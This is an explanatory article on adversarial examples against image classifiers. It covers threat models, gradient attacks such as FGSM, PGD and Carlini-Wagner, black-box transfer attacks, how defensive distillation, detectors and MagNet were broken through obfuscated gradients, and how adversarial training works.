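# Adversarial training and obfuscated gradients: why one defence of image classifiers outlasted the others

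## Adversarial examples and how an attacker finds them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Most research concerns images, where the change can be too faint for a person to see. Between 2015 and 2018 researchers published many defences, and others soon broke most of them. Often the defence had only made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, an effect now called obfuscated gradients. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, kept most of its measured strength.

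An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score, called a logit, for every class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, which is a number that is high when the prediction is bad. It also computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight in the network changed slightly, and uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the pixels, and change the pixels so that the loss rises.

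Researchers in the field commonly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. The standard models used as baselines in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reached 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet.

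Two groups reported the weakness in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* first appeared in 2013, came to the problem through spam filters and malware detectors. They used "evasion attack" to mean manipulating the input to a trained classifier without changing its training data. They made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7, and disguised malicious PDF files by adding keywords common in harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector.

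Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found them for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, changes too small to notice made a well-known ImageNet network label every picture "ostrich". On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) brought accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled a second network with a different design, or one trained on entirely different images.

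### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

Whether a classifier is robust depends on the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask every defender to state a threat model that specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute.

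An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen label, which is harder, so resisting untargeted attacks is stronger evidence that a defence works. Many researchers still use targeted attacks on ImageNet, because some of its 1,000 classes are so similar that confusing them means little. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman.

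The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it, so a budget must be stated with its norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in this norm, the attacker may alter all 3,072 values, each by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Switching one value from black to full brightness gives a smaller ℓ2 norm, 1, but an ℓ∞ norm almost 32 times the budget.

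Neither norm matches human eyesight well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that shifting a picture by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, though nobody would notice the shift, while faint noise on a smooth surface can be easy to see. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm budgets describe real attackers poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test does not show that a classifier would withstand such an attacker.

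The main division by attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but may be able to send it images and see the probabilities it outputs, or only the top label. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, based on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows the method and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. A defence can therefore keep secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each image, but not the algorithm that uses them.

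With a threat model in place, one can define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried. The last word of that definition matters. The quantity one would like to know is the loss under the worst perturbation in the budget, averaged over images:

average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

An attacker looks for the allowed perturbation of an image that maximises the classifier's loss on the true label. Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. An attack only approximates it, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness.

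### Why small changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for nearly the opposite, starting from the simplest classifier there is. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w·x. If an attacker adds a perturbation η, the score becomes w·x + w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best by pushing every value the full distance ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is

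ε · m · n

for n input values with an average absolute weight of m.

Suppose a linear classifier scores a CIFAR-10 image with n = 3,072 values, using weights of average magnitude m = 0.01, and an attacker can change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker can shift the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, which is about 0.96. If the classifier switches class at zero, this is enough to change the class of an image with a score of −0.9. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, about 55 times smaller. The attacker does better by making every change move the score in the same direction, and this advantage grows with the number of values.

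Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits. Deep networks are nonlinear as a whole, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack derived for linear models to damage deep networks too, and a deep network on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images.

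An attacker needs only the gradient, but researchers still dispute how far linearity explains why adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the separate linear pieces a network has along a given direction, and found more in the direction of Goodfellow's attack than in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linearity hypothesis. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that the score of the wrong class rises in close to a straight line along the straight path from an image to its adversarial version. Both findings can be true, since a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight, but the simple picture of one flat region around each image is wrong. Theoretical work on the cause continues, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title gives its result.

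### Following the gradient: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies the linear recipe to any network that has a gradient. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a linear classifier, it finds the worst possible perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. For a deep network, it is a guess that the loss keeps rising in the same direction up to the edge of the budget, but this guess is often good enough to fool the network. In the field's best-known picture, which Mucsányi and colleagues reprint, one such step makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

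Where the loss surface bends, one long step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced it with many short ones, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the image back into the budget. At small and moderate budgets this fooled an ImageNet classifier more often than FGSM did. (They also printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.)

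Projected gradient descent (PGD) is this same loop with a random starting point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. **Random start.** Add to each value of the image a random number between −ε and ε.
2. **Signed step.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image. Move each value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
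3. **Projection.** If a value now lies more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest allowed value. Keep it within the valid pixel range as well.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times, then check the label.

In symbols, with Proj for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The attacker can change it to any value from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

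One run may end on a poor local peak of the loss, so attackers often restart PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the classifier. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the networks they examined, but the conjecture depends on the gradient being a useful guide to adversarial examples. A defence with obfuscated gradients makes the gradient a poor guide without removing the adversarial examples.

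### The smallest successful change

PGD maximises the loss within a fixed budget, whereas the attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Its ℓ2 version minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where the first term keeps the change small and f falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit. If the constant c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack uses binary search to find a good value. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping, the attacker optimises a new variable and passes it through a rescaled tanh, a smooth function whose output stays in that range. Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, and the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst, which was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had mostly suggested. The attack gives a distance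 for each image, which one can compare with any budget afterwards, but it is slow, as Carlini and Wagner ran up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value of c.

### Attacks that need no gradient

Hiding the weights does not stop an attacker. A transfer attack relies on adversarial examples carrying over between models. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it with full white-box access, and submits the results to the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the target's labels. They had the target label a very small set of images and trained a substitute on those labels. They then used the substitute's gradients to generate new images in the directions where its output changed most, had the target label those too, and repeated the cycle. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of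 the resulting adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google with only 800 queries and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. They also showed that adversarial examples transfer between quite different kinds of model, including decision trees.

A score-based attack queries the target and uses the probabilities it returns. The attacker changes one pixel value slightly and divides the change in the loss by the change in the pixel value, which estimates one entry of the gradient. Estimating every entry this way takes many queries (Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 for a single gradient of a 200-by-200 colour image), so practical versions sample a few values at a time. A decision-based attack uses only the label. It can start from any image that the classifier already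 gets wrong, however unlike the original, and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. Both methods are slower than PGD when the gradient is reliable, but they still work when a defence has made the gradient unreliable, so they are also useful to an attacker with full access.

### One success refutes, a failure proves little

Athalye and colleagues write that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The attack must respect the threat model, so an adversarial example with a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 3 does not refute a claim of robustness up to norm 1.5. An attack may fail because there is no adversarial example to find or because it searched badly.

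The 2013 work on PDF malware contains an early case of an attack failing against a vulnerable model. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other detectors that Biggio and colleagues tried, because the networks' output was almost flat for most malicious files. The gradient was therefore close to zero, and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew each file towards known harmless ones, the attack kept going and evaded the same networks far more often.

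A serious test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The attacker works out why existing attacks might fail on the defence and changes the loss, the gradient estimate or the search method to suit. Carlini and colleagues argue that a test without this step has very limited value. They say that running PGD with its default settings is not enough, because researchers chose those settings for earlier defences, and the settings may work badly on a new one.

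## Early defences that failed against an attacker who knew them

Researchers who proposed defences between 2015 and 2017 mostly tested them with existing attacks. Many defences did very well in these tests, then failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them. A prominent example is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* as a low-overhead way to protect any network that ends in a softmax.

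### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Researchers train a large network, record the probabilities it gives for each training image, and train a smaller network to reproduce them. These probabilities, or soft labels, hold more information than plain labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, from which the smaller network learns that the image resembles both digits.

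Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and adds a temperature, T, to the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1.

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature to get soft labels.
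3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attackers depend on large gradients, which let a small change in the pixels cause a large change in the output. They showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of every output probability. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but wrote that this needed further analysis.

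They tested the defence with their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and stopped it after it had changed 112 values. They tried to make the classifier assign each of 100 images from each dataset to each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
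| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients almost disappeared. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The 2015 paper argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

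### Why the gradients vanished, and how a new loss broke the defence

The argument about temperature depends on the logits staying fixed, but training changes them. At a temperature of 100 the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the logits stay large and the softmax no longer scales them down. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

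If the correct class's logit leads the runner-up's by 5 in an ordinary network, the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.7%. If distillation stretches the lead to 500, the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero, and usually the gradient as well. Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which is largest, so the boundaries between classes are where they would be at a temperature of 100. The adversarial examples therefore still exist, but the attack stops because it has no gradient to follow.

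Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T inside the attack, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of MNIST images at the strongest setting, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

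Their later attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, avoids the softmax altogether. For a target class t, Carlini and Wagner used the loss

f(x′) = max( largest logit other than t − logit of t, −κ )

In this attack, a larger κ requires the target class to lead by a wider margin, which makes the network's mistake more confident. The attack succeeded on every distilled network tested, under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and under a norm that counts changed pixels. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 norm nearly doubled, but 0.60 is only about a third of the norm of a perturbation that changes every value in the image by 8/255. The distillation temperature made no difference to the size of the perturbation (correlation −0.05).

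Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with κ raised to 40, and nearly all the resulting images fooled a distilled one. They could not explain why dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again. The inventors of the defence accepted that attackers could now evade it, and in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) they proposed a variant meant to fix its weaknesses.

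### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues had coined the term "gradient masking" for this kind of failure in their paper on black-box attacks, applying it to defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The label stays constant until a different training image becomes the nearest, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier still often fool the original. The term now covers any case where a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that exist, whether or not the defender intended it.

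Gradient masking hides the input changes that fool a model, but the model remains sensitive to them. A transfer attack can find these changes using a substitute model, whose gradients the defence has not altered. Papernot and colleagues showed that such attacks get past defences that had made direct attacks harder. For example, a network trained on one-step attacks resisted 90% of direct attacks but only 61% of those prepared on a substitute.

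### Why detection looked easier

By 2017 several groups had turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. This approach was appealing because a detector can reject an image without identifying what it shows, and an attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. In early experiments, simple networks could also tell attacked images from clean ones with almost perfect accuracy.

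In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers at three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is present. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its weights. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its weights nor the exact training data, so must train a copy and hope that an attack on the copy also works on the original.

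Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had suggested, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector that read the network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of their stronger attacks and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images.

The perfect-knowledge attacker beat all ten defences. In the table below, distortion means the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most.

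| Family | What the detectors used | Result with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier (three detectors) | Differences learned from clean and attacked images, in the pixels or inner layers | Distortion rose by 10–13% on MNIST and by at most 34% on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal component analysis (three) | Unusual activity along particular directions, or an input reduced to the main directions | Two were no better than an ordinary convolutional network; the third had already failed at zero knowledge |
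| Statistical comparison (two) | Differences between groups of images, or unusual values in the last hidden layer | The first had already failed at zero knowledge; the second raised distortion from 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST but did not work on CIFAR-10 |
| Randomness or blurring (two) | Predictions that change when units in the network switch off at random, or a blurred input | Blurring added nothing; randomness raised distortion from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |

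Some apparent signs of an attack were artefacts of the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial examples seemed detectable because they put unusual weight on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always blank in real digits but slightly grey in adversarial examples. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference disappeared.

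### One detector in detail

Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate network to output a positive score for attacked images and a negative score for clean ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of the zero-knowledge attacks. (On CIFAR-10, which its designers had made no claims about, catching 70% meant rejecting 40% of clean images.)

To beat the classifier and detector together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits. The score of the extra class is

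(D(x) + 1) × (largest ordinary logit)

where D(x) is the detector's score. Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 10. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores 15 and wins, so the merged classifier reports an attack. If the detector's score is −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and loses. Any image that the merged classifier puts in an ordinary class has therefore passed the detector. The attacker can run the usual attack on the merged classifier, aim for a wrong ordinary class, and fool both networks at once. This worked every time on MNIST, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

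An attacker with limited knowledge could also defeat this detector. Carlini and Wagner attacked it and a closely related detector by training a copy of each on half of the data, and reported identical results for both. The attack transferred 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than a transfer attack on undefended networks.

The merged score works well as a loss because it is nearly linear in the logits, so one constant can balance the size of the perturbation against the need to fool the networks throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner used the same method against the detector based on random switching, but the detector caught 60% of the attacks. Its score came from softmax probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant worked well. They then fixed the random choices in several copies of the network and attacked all the copies together. This attack succeeded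 98% of the time. They still rated the detector the best of the ten, and the only one they had not completely broken.

### MagNet

A detector trained on adversarial examples may learn to recognise only the attacks it has seen. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) avoids this by training autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on ordinary images alone. These should reconstruct unusual images badly, so MagNet rejects any image with a large reconstruction error. It passes the reconstructions of the remaining images to the unmodified classifier, to remove perturbations too small to detect. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks among them at random.

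Meng and Chen claimed protection only against an attacker who has the classifier's weights and knows that MagNet is in use, but lacks the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to this threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that would fool the classifier and pass the detector with all of them. These images also fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection because an attacker who knows the method can train autoencoders similar enough for the attack to transfer.

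The same paper showed that the standard attack broke two other defences. One, APE-GAN, used a network to clean each image before classification. Cleaning left the adversarial examples further from the original images than they had been before.

### Combining weak defences

Many of these defences made attacks slightly harder, so combining several might have made them much harder. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on three combinations. The first, feature squeezing, rounds colours to fewer levels to remove small changes to many pixels, and separately applies a median filter to remove large changes to a few. It compares the classifier's output on the original, rounded and filtered images, and rejects the image if the outputs disagree. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy at telling clean images from simple attacks.

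He and colleagues found images that passed the check and fooled the classifier in every case they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion needed rose from 0.214 without a defence to 0.601 with the combined defence. Their attack had needed 0.945 against colour rounding alone. A combination should not be easier to fool than one of its parts, so the attack on colour rounding probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. On MNIST, the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 4.76. They called this very small, but Carlini and Wagner had judged that people begin to notice changes on MNIST at about 3.8.

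The second combination was a group of classifiers, most of which specialised in particular sets of classes. The attack made every relevant classifier give the same wrong label, with an average distortion of 2.50 on MNIST.

The third defence combined three of the ten detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The distortion needed to evade detection on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. He et al. suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they attacked each one separately and tried the resulting images on the others. Images made to evade the inner-layer detector also evaded Gong's detector 51% of the time and the last-hidden-layer detector 92% of the time. Images made to evade the last-hidden-layer detector transferred less often, about 20% of the time. The detectors often failed on the same images, which limited the benefit of combining them.

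### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of up to ε/2. Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within 8/255. An attacker then changes the image by at most 4/255. If the detector rejects the result, the classifier searches all images within another 4/255 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed because the clean original is in range, and the label must be correct because any image the search finds lies within 8/255 of the original.

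The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the accuracy claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known, although none of the papers reported such a result.

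A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves the same suspicion as a direct claim to have built one, even if the implied classifier is allowed unlimited computing time. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computation of this kind into robustness, and that the evidence points to a shortage of training data as the main limit. Constructing the classifier from the detector requires no additional data.

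## How to train a classifier on its own adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the images a network learns from but not the network's design. The defender repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced it with a multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and derived the whole procedure from one objective.

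### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on unmodified images. That goal takes no account of an attacker, so Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, argue that nobody should be surprised when the resulting network fails against one. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst allowed perturbation instead. With θ for the weights, the objective is

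min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimisation is training, which searches for weights that keep even the worst-case loss low. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can fit the perturbation to the finished weights, as the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains. This matches the white-box threat model. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, a field that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945.

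If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the usual cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An image is therefore guaranteed to have no adversarial example within the budget if its inner maximum, the worst-case loss within that budget, is below ln 2. However, this maximum is difficult to compute.

### A case where the worst perturbation is known

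For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Call the two classes +1 and −1, and define the margin as y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. As in the earlier linear example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, and the margin falls by that amount. For the logistic loss, the standard choice with two classes, Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give the worst-case loss as

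max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ln(1 + exp(−y w·(x + δ))) = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

Suppose an input x = (1, 0.2) belongs to class +1 and the attacker's budget is 0.3. The table compares two sets of weights.

| Weights | Clean margin | ‖w‖₁ | Worst-case margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| (0.5, 5) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 − 0.3 × 5.5 = −0.15 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

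Ordinary training selects the weights (0.5, 5) over (1, 0) because they have the larger clean margin. But those weights rely heavily on an input value of only 0.2, which an attack with a budget of 0.3 can make negative. The classifier then gets the attacked input wrong, so adversarial training selects (1, 0) instead.

### How to improve the weights against a moving attacker

To lower the worst-case loss, the defender needs its gradient with respect to the weights. This looks awkward, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, shows that the defender can ignore this change under certain conditions. The allowed perturbations must form a closed and bounded set, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must exist and vary continuously. If a single perturbation δ* then gives the highest loss,

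∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The defender can find the worst perturbation, treat it as fixed, and compute an ordinary training gradient on the perturbed image.

In the linear example, the worst input for the weights (0.5, 5) is (0.7, −0.1). The gradient of the worst-case margin with respect to the weights is also (0.7, −0.1), while the gradient of the clean margin is (1, 0.2). Ordinary training would therefore raise the second weight further, and adversarial training would lower it.

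### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and ran seven PGD steps of size 2. Training repeats these steps:

1. **Draw a batch** of labelled training images, with the usual random crops and flips.
2. **Attack the current weights.** Run the seven PGD steps on each image, from a random starting point within the budget.
3. **Compute the training gradient.** Take the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels, and compute its gradient with respect to the weights while holding the perturbations fixed.
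4. **Update the weights** with one step of gradient descent, discard the perturbed images and return to the first step.

The defender has to generate new adversarial examples for each update because the old ones were made for weights that have since changed. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, enough to move most pixel values from their random starting point to either limit of the perturbation budget. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so one update takes eight pairs of passes, seven for the attack and one to update the weights, compared with one pair in ordinary training.

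Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each batch, because every image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. According to the tutorial, without a random start the network can learn a loss surface that slopes gently at the training images but steeply just beside them. The tutorial adds that people often mix in some unmodified images to improve clean accuracy slightly, but Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images. For MNIST, they used a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale and 40 steps of 0.01.

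### Where Danskin's theorem does not apply

Real networks break the theorem's conditions in three ways. The least serious is that the loss has no gradient at some points. Most networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so the gradient is undefined where a unit switches between the two. Mądry and colleagues argue that this does not matter in practice because training will almost never land on such a point.

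A more serious gap is that PGD finds a peak of the loss that may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies within a region where this peak is the highest. The update then lowers the loss for the adversarial example that PGD found, though a worse one may exist elsewhere. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is inexact. The error can be large enough to stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a perturbation short of the worst gives a gradient of zero. This is a reason to use a strong attack in the inner step, and the tutorial reports that training works better the closer the attack comes to the maximum.

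The third gap appears when several perturbations produce the same maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), with a counterexample in which such a step fails to lower that loss, however small the step is.

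Training against one perturbation can make a network more vulnerable to another. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations, which give losses of 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. The gradient for the first perturbation is (1, 2), so a step against it might change the weights to a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the attacker switches to the second perturbation. Lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

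Latorre and colleagues designed an update that accounts for such ties. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training, and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values within the network using averages over the batch. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

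Even with exact attacks, adversarial training can be slow. For the linear classifier, the worst-case loss is a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Feng and Paudice proved that if some linear classifier gets every allowed perturbation of every training input right, gradient descent with any constant step size turns the weights towards the direction with the largest worst-case margin. But the error in direction shrinks only like (ln ln t)/(ln t) after t steps, a quantity that falls from about 0.28 at a thousand steps to 0.19 at a million. They also proved that no single rate of convergence for the loss holds on all datasets, because for any budget and any number of steps they could construct a dataset on which the loss was still well above its minimum.

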